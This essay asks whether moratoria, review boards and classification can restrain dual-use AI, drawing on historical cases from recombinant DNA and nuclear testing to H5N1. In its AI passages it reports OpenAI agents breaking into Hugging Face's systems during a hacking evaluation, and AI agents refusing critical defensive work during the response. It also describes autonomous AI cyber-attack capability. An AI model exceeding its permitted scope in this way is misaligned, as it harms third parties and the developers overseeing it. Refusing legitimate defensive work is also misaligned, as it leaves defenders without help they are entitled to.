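# Can voluntary moratoria, review boards and classification govern dual-use AI over the long term?

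## What are these three instruments, and what would it mean for them to work?

Scientists, companies and governments use moratoria, review boards and classification to hold back technologies that can do serious harm. A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A review board examines work case by case and can advise on it, delay it or refuse it. Classification legally restricts information to people whom a government has cleared. Governments have classified nuclear physics, biologists briefly halted some genetic engineering around the time of the Asilomar conference of 1975, and an expert board has read bird flu papers before journals printed them. The newest candidates for these controls are AI systems that can break into computer networks with little or no human direction.

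### What makes a technology dual-use

Governments could simply ban a technology that had no good use, but dual-use technologies are harder to govern. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) point out that the loosest definition of dual-use, anything people can use for good or bad purposes, includes kitchen knives. These account for at least half of knife crimes, yet nobody blames the manufacturers, and a definition that includes them is too broad to help a regulator. They suggest, as one remedy, requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The definition that fits best is therefore a technology that can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends.

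US export control rules, which limit passing goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or foreign nationals, still use an older sense of "dual-use". They apply the word to items with civil uses as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. The two senses often agree, as they do for uranium enrichment. They differ when a laboratory alters bird flu so that it spreads through the air between mammals, in order to learn which mutations to watch for. The work has no military purpose, but an accident could start a pandemic. The Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004, covers this case because its definition includes research whose results others could directly divert to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security. Grinbaum and Adomaitis adopt this second sense and see nothing in its wording that limits it to biology.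 It also suits hacking better, since a criminal who locks up a hospital's records may have no connection to any army.

### What each instrument acts on

A moratorium suspends an activity, as when a fishing port agrees not to catch cod until stocks recover. Applying the agreement takes little judgement in any single case, because anyone on the quay can see whether the boats have gone out. Disputes arise over borderline cases, such as whether cod caught in a net meant for haddock counts as a breach.

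A review board rules on individual proposals, as a planning committee does with house extensions. The committee considers the drawings and the neighbouring property for each extension, while other building in the town continues. Its weakness is that it sees only what applicants submit.

Classification restricts access to a particular piece of information. An examination board does something similar on a small scale when it keeps the exam paper sealed until the morning of the exam but lets pupils study whatever they like. If the paper leaks, the board can write another, but a leaked physics secret can't be replaced because the underlying physics stays the same.

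### The vocabulary of hacking

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. For example, a hotel's door locks might open to any card inserted upside down. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US government's standards institute, defines the term more broadly to include weak procedures and controls, such as a night porter who never asks for names. An exploit is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. In the hotel, it could be inserting a card upside down, or a gadget that does this on every door in the corridor.

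A flaw is a zero-day as long as the lock's maker doesn't know about it and so cannot fix it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry also requires that the vulnerability was previously unknown. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre in the United States that coordinates responses to software flaws, lists three common definitions for "zero-day exploit" alone. Some definitions depend on what the maker knew when the flaw became public, others on whether a fix was available by then. If a maker was warned privately but had released no fix when the flaw became public six months later, the flaw would be a zero-day under the second kind of definition but not the first. The strict sense, a flaw unknown to the maker, matters most for questions of restraint, because the maker cannot start on a repair.

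Autonomous offensive cyber capability is an AI system's ability to plan and carry out a network attack without step-by-step human direction. A working version of that definition appears in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Under the company's own safety rules a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human intervention;
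- given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach this level. In one of the company's tests, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8 (the component that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser), the model found two more flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attack. OpenAI then began disclosing both to the software's maintainers, so the same discovery that aided an attack could also lead to a repair. All of this is OpenAI's account of its own tests against its own threshold.

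Testers can run such attacks safely in a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack or defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes two in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. One involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The attacks are long so that a model has to combine different skills over many actions.

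Success on a cyber range proves less than success against a real network. When Anthropic's model Mythos Preview completed a range, AISI cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result showed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI has since built a harder range with automated protection but still no human defenders, and that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

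The last pair of terms, closed and open-weight, describes who holds the model. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that runs them. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own machines, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's file, run it and alter it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that conditional releases lie between the two. One example is restricted access, in which the developer offers a model, or some of its functions, only to vetted users.

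The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, cut off a user, or change its mind later, but nobody can do this with open weights that thousands of strangers have already copied. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. A review board may therefore be able to reverse a mistaken approval of a closed model, but not of a release of weights. The lead time is the number of months between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

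### Voluntary and binding

A restraint is voluntary if an actor accepts it and faces no legal penalty for dropping it, and binding if the law attaches a penalty. A laboratory that abandons a voluntary pause may still lose colleagues and damage its reputation. A freeze on federal research grants falls between the two, because it stops laboratories that depend on those grants but not those with enough private funding.

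Whether a rule is binding depends on what happens to someone who ignores it, not on the status of the body that runs it. In many countries, the law forbids a drug trial until an ethics committee has approved it. The committee may consist of unpaid doctors and a few lay volunteers, but its refusal still stops the trial. A ministry with full legal powers, by contrast, can run a food-labelling code that any manufacturer may abandon without consequence.

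The legal status of a practice can also change. According to IISD, a small number of places are beginning to turn some practices for managing AI risk into legal requirements.

### Three tests

Judging whether a moratorium, review board or classification scheme worked means asking whether the participants complied, whether the restraint lasted as long as the danger did, and whether anyone used the time it provided to reduce the danger. Each question needs a separate answer because an arrangement can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

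Compliance is the easiest to ask about, but it can mislead. If ten of eleven laboratories join a pause and all ten honour it, compliance is perfect, yet the eleventh may still do the dangerous thing. Compliance also proves little if none of the participants could yet do what they had promised not to do. And some compliance is very hard to observe, because a copied secret may leave no trace for years, whereas anyone can see that a fishing boat is idle.

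How long a restraint must last depends on the danger. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program, the maker needs 60 days to write a fix, and customers take another 90 to install it. The details have to stay secret for those 150 days, and a leak on day 200 would do little harm. No comparable fix makes a city less vulnerable to a nuclear weapon, so keeping a weapon's design secret for 20 years may still not be enough.

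The third test is what people did in the meantime. If every participant keeps to a six-month pause but nobody repairs anything, the pause only postpones the danger. An imperfectly kept secret that gives defenders two useful years may do more good. In one small example of such useful work, AISI gave its engineering and security teams two weeks to attack a trial copy of its own research platform with advanced AI models, and they found and fixed several real problems. A delay in the spread of hacking tools would have to leave time for the same kind of work across hospitals, banks and power companies.

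### Why an ending is not a failure

Some restraints are meant to last only until a more permanent arrangement is in place. If one ends at that point, it has done its job and should not be counted as a failure.

In the dispute over bird flu research, two restrictions ended in different ways. After two teams altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals, critics pressed for limits on both the research and its publication. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that the limits on publication lasted only a few months and ended once the scientists had revised their article. Whether those limits succeeded depends on how much of the danger the revision removed, which cannot be judged from the dates alone. A freeze on federal funding for such work lasted until 2017, when the government lifted it after publishing a framework of standing rules for the research.

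OpenAI describes a similar sequence over a much shorter period. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and used the time to isolate its training systems better and widen its monitoring. It held back a larger training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. In this case, however, OpenAI itself wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them.

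Replacing a restraint with a new rule therefore doesn't automatically count as success. It counts only if the new rule covers the same activity and the same people, and somebody applies it. If the new rule is weaker than the old one, the change counts as erosion, which is the weakening of a restraint by breach, exemption, reinterpretation, non-use or replacement. A restraint can also erode without formally ending. For example, a ban that stays in force for 30 years has still failed if officials granted every exemption anyone asked for.

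### Why software is a hard case

A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and conspicuous plants can produce. Inspectors can visit the plants and weigh what comes out. Software has no such material to count. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) observed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that attackers may struggle to obtain powerful computers or drones but can get software and scientific findings much more easily, and that other people reproduced many new AI algorithms within days or weeks. They judged that limiting the spread of particular advances would probably be difficult. Once a system can perform a task, more copies or more computing power let it perform the task many more times, with no need to recruit and train another hacker for each attack.

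One qualification has become more important since then. Training the most capable models now takes vast numbers of scarce, specialised chips. That scarcity makes the file hard to produce, but copying it costs almost nothing, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did.

The deeper difficulty is that attack and defence draw on the same skill. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of systems that examine software for vulnerabilities, which are equally useful to attackers and defenders. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of 430 test tasks built on existing vulnerabilities, is meant to find where help for defenders becomes help for attackers. It splits the work into analysing a flaw, writing a proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw is real) and writing a full exploit, and it assesses how much more effort would turn a model's answer into something harmful. Maintainers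 need the analysis, and they often need the proof of concept before they can repair the flaw, but an answer that contains both gives an attacker much of what an exploit requires.

This means that restraint also hinders defenders. While Hugging Face was responding to the July attack, advanced AI agents refused to help with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. OpenAI concedes that its safety checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate security work. A moratorium on looking for flaws would do more harm, because it would stop the people who report flaws for repair and leave those flaws in place for anyone who ignored the moratorium. OpenAI chose instead to stagger access to Astra's advanced cyber functions, starting with a small group of testers and then expanding to a wider circle of defenders.

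## How long have voluntary moratoria held?

Voluntary moratoria on dangerous work have lasted from seven months to more than 30 years. The shortest, on some genetic engineering experiments, ended much as planned. The longest, on nuclear test explosions, had not openly ended by October 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the United States to resume testing.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to a carrier, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange). They then let a bacterium multiply the result, known as recombinant DNA. They usually used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a new piece of DNA might escape from the laboratory and spread. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy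 of Sciences to consider the danger. In July 1974 its eleven-member committee, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, responded with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), now usually called the Berg letter.

The eleven asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that such strains did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance to useful drugs;
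- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to carriers that copy themselves.

For a third type, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial carriers, they asked researchers only to take care. The deferral was to last until the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year and conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated.

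Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That is hard to prove, since nobody inspected laboratories. A violation would probably have come to light only if the scientist published the result or a colleague complained. But few groups could do the work yet, and the committee included several of the people who had opened up the field, such as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were holding back their own work while asking their rivals to do the same.

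About 150 scientists from several countries, and some lawyers, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. According to the conference's summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), they were particularly concerned with whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work could restart under safety precautions matched to the risk, including using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but that the most dangerous experiments should stay off limits. The full pause had therefore lasted seven months. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow, though it later relaxed them.

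The moratorium did about as well as one can on the three tests of compliance, duration and use of the time, but it covered only part of the danger. Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again* quotes two historians on what the organisers kept off the agenda at Asilomar. Susan Wright lists future military, industrial and medical applications, and Matthew Cobb singles out biological weapons. Wain-Hobson campaigns against risky virus research, but the historians' point doesn't depend on his views. The scientists had limited their own work to prevent accidents in their laboratories, which is easier than restraining a government that wants a weapon.

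### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

The first nuclear test moratorium involved three governments whose armed forces wanted to keep testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958, as public alarm about fallout grew. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same.

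The Americans and British first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, if the Soviet Union also stopped. All three powers then hurried through a last round of tests. Nobody built the network, because the two sides could not agree on who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site.

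The moratorium began with a near-breach, as Soviet tests continued into November 1958. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this freed the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension. When the year ran out, he extended it by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. He then announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the promise would lapse on 31 December, after which the country would be free to test but would give notice first. His Secretary of State, Christian Herter, had privately suggested treating the moratorium as week to week, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. For the last 20 of the moratorium's roughly 34 months, then, the United States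 refrained from testing with no commitment except to give notice before it resumed.

France never joined the moratorium. In August 1959 its officials said they were free to explode a bomb in the Sahara until the Geneva talks produced an agreement, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *French Bomb*. France held its first test in February 1960 and had exploded four devices in the air over Algeria by the following spring. In January 1961 several British MPs asked the prime minister to bring France in, to no effect. France's tests also gave the Soviet Union a grievance. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, Moscow Radio claimed that the United States had been collecting test data from France all along, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*. The claim served Soviet propaganda and may have been false, but such accusations are likely when a moratorium leaves out an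 ally of one side.

The suspension held back weapons work on both sides. Time reported that it hindered American work on compact weapons with less fallout. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued at the start of the Kennedy administration that it was endangering national security. A US intelligence estimate of 7 September 1961, the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), lists defence against missiles as probably the Soviet military's most urgent need, followed by very large and very small bombs and designs that used less nuclear fuel.

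The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. American analysts believed that it had decided in late July, when a crisis over Berlin added a political motive to the military one, and that crews had been preparing the test sites as a contingency for many months. The analysts could not be sure that the Soviet Union had complied with the moratorium before it resumed testing. In a fuller version of the estimate, CIA (1961) analysts wrote of what the new tests might exploit "if" there had been secret ones.

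The United States followed with underground tests in mid-September. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in about 16 months of 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as three countries had exploded in the air in the six years before the moratorium. The moratorium had only postponed much of the testing, but it gave the two sides time to negotiate. They eventually gave up on banning underground tests, which they could not verify. Washington first asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil and was later willing to consider five or six, but Moscow would not accept more than three. The treaty of August 1963 therefore banned tests only in the air, in space and under water.

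Unlike the moratorium, that treaty was legally binding, but it did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. It greatly benefited public health by ending American, Soviet and British testing in the atmosphere, though France and China ignored it and tested there for years.

### Nuclear tests since the 1990s

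Governments joined the current halt in nuclear testing one at a time. The Soviet Union shut its test site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in August 1991, and the United States held its last explosive test in 1992. France had also stopped, but in 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests over the following year, according to The Moscow Times' *Can French Ride Test Storm?* He insisted that France would still help complete a worldwide ban in 1996. France did help complete the ban, and the halt continued after its tests ended.

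The result was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion but has never come into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries. Nine have not ratified it, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The same report says there have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea carried out the most recent test in 2017.

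Detection has improved greatly since 1958. The treaty's monitoring network is to have 337 stations and laboratories that detect ground tremors, sound waves in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told the Russian journalist Chernenko that more than 90 per cent of the network is ready (*«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, "It alarms me when states contemplate a return to nuclear tests"). Russia still sends data from the 32 sites on its territory. But inspectors can visit a suspicious site only once the treaty is in force, and the network cannot reliably detect explosions below the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT.

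The present dispute concerns explosions below that limit. In October 2025 Trump directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not this department, tests nuclear weapons, and some listeners thought he meant missiles. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, made the meaning clearer. He ruled out huge atmospheric explosions but said the United States was ready to match secret low-yield tests that he attributed to China and Russia (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Both governments deny the charge.

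Yeaw's main evidence was a small seismic event on 22 June 2020, measured in Kazakhstan, which he attributed to an explosion muffled by a large underground cavity. Floyd replied that his network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but he acknowledged the 500-tonne limit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese site. None of this settles whether China cheated. Yeaw concluded that a treaty whose monitors miss such tests is a "fig leaf". Supporters of the treaty argue instead that short-notice inspections would help to settle such questions, and the American failure to ratify is one of the obstacles to them.

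Trump's order had not led to a nuclear explosion by 9 October 2026, according to Daryl Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) for the Arms Control Association. In March an official had told senators that there was still no decision on what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept: US Still Assessing How to Test Nuclear Weapons* (2026). On 30 September the US nuclear weapons agency set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives, to get better at detecting other countries' small tests (NNSA, 2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to follow it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

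This halt has lasted so much longer than the first partly because it suits the country best placed to break it. By Kimball's figures, the United States conducted more than half of all nuclear explosions in history, so it has the most data to rely on. In Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025), specialists warned that other countries would answer American tests with their own and use them to catch up. In complaining of an "intolerable disadvantage", Yeaw is disputing whether the halt still favours the United States.

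### Bird flu, 2012–13

The H5N1 pause was much smaller. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams that had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, announced a 60-day pause on experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on any work with the live viruses the two teams had already made. The pause did not cover studies of strains found in nature. The researchers wanted time to explain the work's benefits and to let governments decide on conditions for it.

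The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. Outsiders had no way to monitor it because they couldn't see what researchers were giving ferrets inside sealed laboratories. The signatories could monitor one another to some extent, since few laboratories had both the equipment and the permits for the work. In January 2013, 40 scientists declared the pause over, but only in countries that had settled their rules. US-funded work had to wait until the US government published its own rules, and the federal funding freeze followed in 2014.

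So the scientists who had declared the pause also decided when it had achieved enough. How much it held back research is harder to judge. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University blamed the difficulty of doing research in this area for gaps in what is known about the H5N1 now circulating in birds and cows. The voluntary pause accounted for one year of the more than a decade of barriers she described, but her complaint explains why the researchers were impatient to restart.

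### Gene-edited babies

Editing an embryo's DNA makes changes that the child can pass on to its own children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, backed by the science academies of the United States, Britain and China, issued a statement on the practice. They called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos, and they avoided the word "moratorium". Nobody signed up to the statement, so it has no count of parties, but in principle it applied to every fertility clinic in the world with access to editing tools.

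A breach would also be very hard to detect, because an edited baby looks like any other and only a genetic test aimed at the right place would show the difference. The world learned of the first edited babies in November 2018 mainly because the scientist responsible wanted it to. He Jiankui, who worked in Shenzhen, expected admiration when he announced, on the eve of a second summit, that he had edited twin girls as embryos in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, not for defying the 2015 statement.

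That restraint had lasted just under three years when one man broke it, and most of his colleagues kept to it afterwards. In 2019 several prominent scientists responded by calling for a formal, fixed-term moratorium. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members mostly work on treatments for patients already born, so a ban on editing embryos barely restricts their work and protects their field's reputation. Clinics and start-ups outside those organisations are the most likely to want to edit embryos.

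### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to do so, warned that it might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They asked researchers not to make mirror bacteria and funders not to support the work unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real. They did not object to making individual mirror-image molecules, which are useful as drugs.

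The call quickly attracted support. About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in early 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. According to an account in *Science* that Wain-Hobson quotes, there was wide agreement on drawing a red line around mirror life, but none on dangerous pathogens, artificial intelligence or synthetic cells. Wain-Hobson calls mirror life "an easy target". He argues that its dangers are perhaps a decade away and that the NIH had not already taken a side on it, as it had on modified flu viruses, which were already in laboratory freezers.

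He means this as a criticism of the scientists, but it is also a reason to adopt moratoria early, since nobody yet has a laboratory, grant or career that depends on a finished mirror bacterium. The drawback is that the restraint is untested, because nobody is yet able to break it. Decisions will be harder about intermediate steps, such as a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, which would be useful in itself but would also bring a whole organism closer.

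### Comparing the cases

| Moratorium | Actors | Visibility of a breach | Cost of waiting | How long it lasted and how it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Eleven signatories and a small field | Low: publication or a colleague's report | Moderate: delayed experiments | Seven months; scientists replaced it with safety rules |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments; France stayed out | High in the air, low for small underground tests | High: weapons programmes on both sides | About 34 months; the Soviet Union resumed testing |
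| Nuclear tests since the 1990s | Five main nuclear powers, with India and Pakistan after 1998 | High above about 500 tonnes, low below it | Low for the United States, higher for newer nuclear states | No open end by October 2026; the United States has threatened one |
| H5N1 transmissibility, 2012–13 | 39 signatories in a small field | Low outside the laboratories | Moderate: delayed flu research | One year, against 60 days planned; the signatories ended it |
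| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | No signatories; any capable clinic | Very low | Low for most scientists, high for a few | Just under three years to the first known breach; calls for a formal moratorium followed |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | 38 authors and their supporters | Low in a laboratory | Low so far | Still in place; nobody can yet make one |

A success rate calculated from this table would be unreliable, because the table covers famous moratoria, which are not a random sample. Historians rarely record a scientist who asked colleagues to stop and got no replies, or a laboratory that quietly dropped an experiment. Dramatic failures, such as the Soviet resumption of 1961, are remembered too, so it isn't clear which way the sample is skewed.

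A second problem is that a lasting moratorium proves little if nobody wanted to break it. Mirror bacteria are the clearest case, but the long halt in nuclear testing has some of the same weakness. The countries that tested after 1996 were India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had the most to learn from an explosion, while the country with the most test data did not test.

Moratoria are more informative when someone able to break them badly wanted to. Generals in both superpowers pressed for nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, flu researchers were eager to resume their ferret experiments, and He Jiankui wanted to be the first to create gene-edited babies. Those three moratoria lasted between one and three years before someone ended or broke them. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a better guide than the 30-year nuclear halt to how long a pause might last among rivals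 who all expect to gain by ending it.

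## What have scientific review boards stopped?

American review boards for risky biology have delayed some experiments and changed others, but they have refused very few. Their power over scientists comes mainly from funding, since the government pays for much of the country's biomedical research and can attach conditions to its grants.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The Berg letter of 1974 asked the NIH to set up a committee on recombinant DNA, and the NIH did so that October. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee helped draft the 1976 guidelines, which sorted experiments by risk and set laboratory precautions for each class. They also banned six kinds of work, including copying the genes for potent toxins and releasing engineered organisms outdoors. A scientist who wanted an exception had to make a case to the committee, and the NIH director decided after hearing its advice.

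A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, but companies without such grants could choose whether to submit their plans. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried engineered DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without approval from reviewers at home. The NIH cut off some of his funding, but only after he had treated the patients.

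The NIH soon exempted most experiments from the committee's review. In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was too weak to start an epidemic even with foreign genes added. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria, exposed mice to them and found the DNA far less infectious than the virus. Between 1978 and 1982 the NIH lowered the required precautions, exempted most work with K-12 and replaced the outright bans with a requirement for review.

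For K-12, the loosening looks more like a response to evidence than an erosion of the rules. The exemptions followed tests of the organism, and no known epidemic has come from it since. The NIH also stayed strict about the experiments that the Berg letter had listed first. Both its officials and a local committee must still approve some transfers of drug resistance and the copying of genes for the most potent toxins. But the reassuring evidence concerned one weakened bacterium, and critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that commercial competition also drove the loosening. Decisions about many other organisms passed to committees inside universities. The University of Wisconsin's committee later approved one of the two bird flu experiments that caused a dispute in 2011.

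Even when the national committee did examine a case, it was sometimes others who stopped the work. In 1983 the committee approved a field trial of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. A federal judge halted the trial the next year because the NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects.

During the 1980s the committee turned to gene therapy, which puts new genes into a patient's cells. It questioned researchers in public and asked for changes before the first approved treatment began in 1990. In 1997 the NIH gave up its power to approve or reject individual trials, and in 2019 it ended the committee's review of them. Officials argued that local committees and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, already reviewed the trials. For gene therapy, they were a fair replacement because the FDA can legally forbid a trial, but no equivalent regulator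 existed for most laboratory experiments.

NIH renamed the committee and assigned it to advise on emerging technologies. Third World Network (2020), an advocacy group, complained that no national body now reviewed proposed experiments, with limited exceptions. According to NIH (2026), the guidelines still bind institutions that take NIH money, and each must register a local biosafety committee. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing the guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight to all biohazards, including unmodified germs, and ease the rules for low-risk work.

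### The biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

The anthrax letters of 2001 turned attention from accidents to deliberate misuse. According to the National Academies, the Fink Report then identified seven kinds of experiment that could make biological weapons easier to develop, and led the government to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board could give advice but had no power to stop an experiment or a publication.

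In the autumn of 2011 the government asked the board about two papers on making H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam had sent one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had sent the other to *Nature*. In December the board unanimously advised the journals to print the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Its members thought a pandemic could do so much harm that even an uncertain risk outweighed the benefits of full publication. Both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to pass the withheld details to scientists who needed them.

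Officials had no such system by the following spring. In February 2012 flu specialists convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March, read revised manuscripts and heard a classified briefing. It then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

The majority now doubted that the papers would give an attacker immediate help, and thought health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for in birds. The authors had also made it clearer that the viruses were less deadly than many people feared, since Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching his virus through the air. Another reason was that the government had just issued a policy for reviewing such work earlier. The six dissenters still thought Fouchier's paper too dangerous to print in full.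 One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication.

Both papers were published by the end of June, so the board delayed them by about half a year. It had little chance of doing more because it became involved so late. By then the NIH had paid for the experiments, the viruses were in freezers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011.

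Editors have sometimes withheld details without a board. The National Academies describe how Barbara Jasny, an editor at *Science*, handled a paper on gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. She had no specific policy to guide her, so she consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and chose to limit what the journal printed.

### The funding pause and the panel that followed

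In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The pause initially halted 21 projects, by the NIH director's count, but the NIH let ten of them continue over the next three years.

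Critics say other work escaped the pause entirely. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) faults the NIH for continuing to fund experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials maintain that this work did not meet the pause's definition. The NIH both funded the work and applied the definition, so its critics had no independent ruling to cite.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, adopted a new review framework. A departmental panel would review projects before they were funded, but only if the funding agency referred them, and it could only advise that agency. The agency was to refer work that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a more dangerous version of a germ that could cause a pandemic.

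By early 2023 the panel had reviewed just three projects. It cleared two, which continued the ferret experiments of the laboratories that produced the 2011 papers. The researchers on the third switched to a less risky approach. Reason reports that critics say the panel should also have reviewed the Wuhan experiments but never did.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the system in January 2023. It found that the department had set no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so officials could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal. The department had also disclosed too little about who reviewed projects and what expertise they had. Outsiders could not tell whether the count of three meant that very few scientists wanted to do such work or that the NIH kept most of it away from the panel, because there was no public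 list of the proposals that officials considered but did not refer.

### A policy overturned the day before it took effect

*Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* identifies "substantial gaps" in both the 2017 framework and an older policy on dual-use research. The White House and the NIH had begun reviewing both at the start of 2022. As a result, OSTP, the White House science office, issued a single policy in May 2024 to replace the frameworks of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

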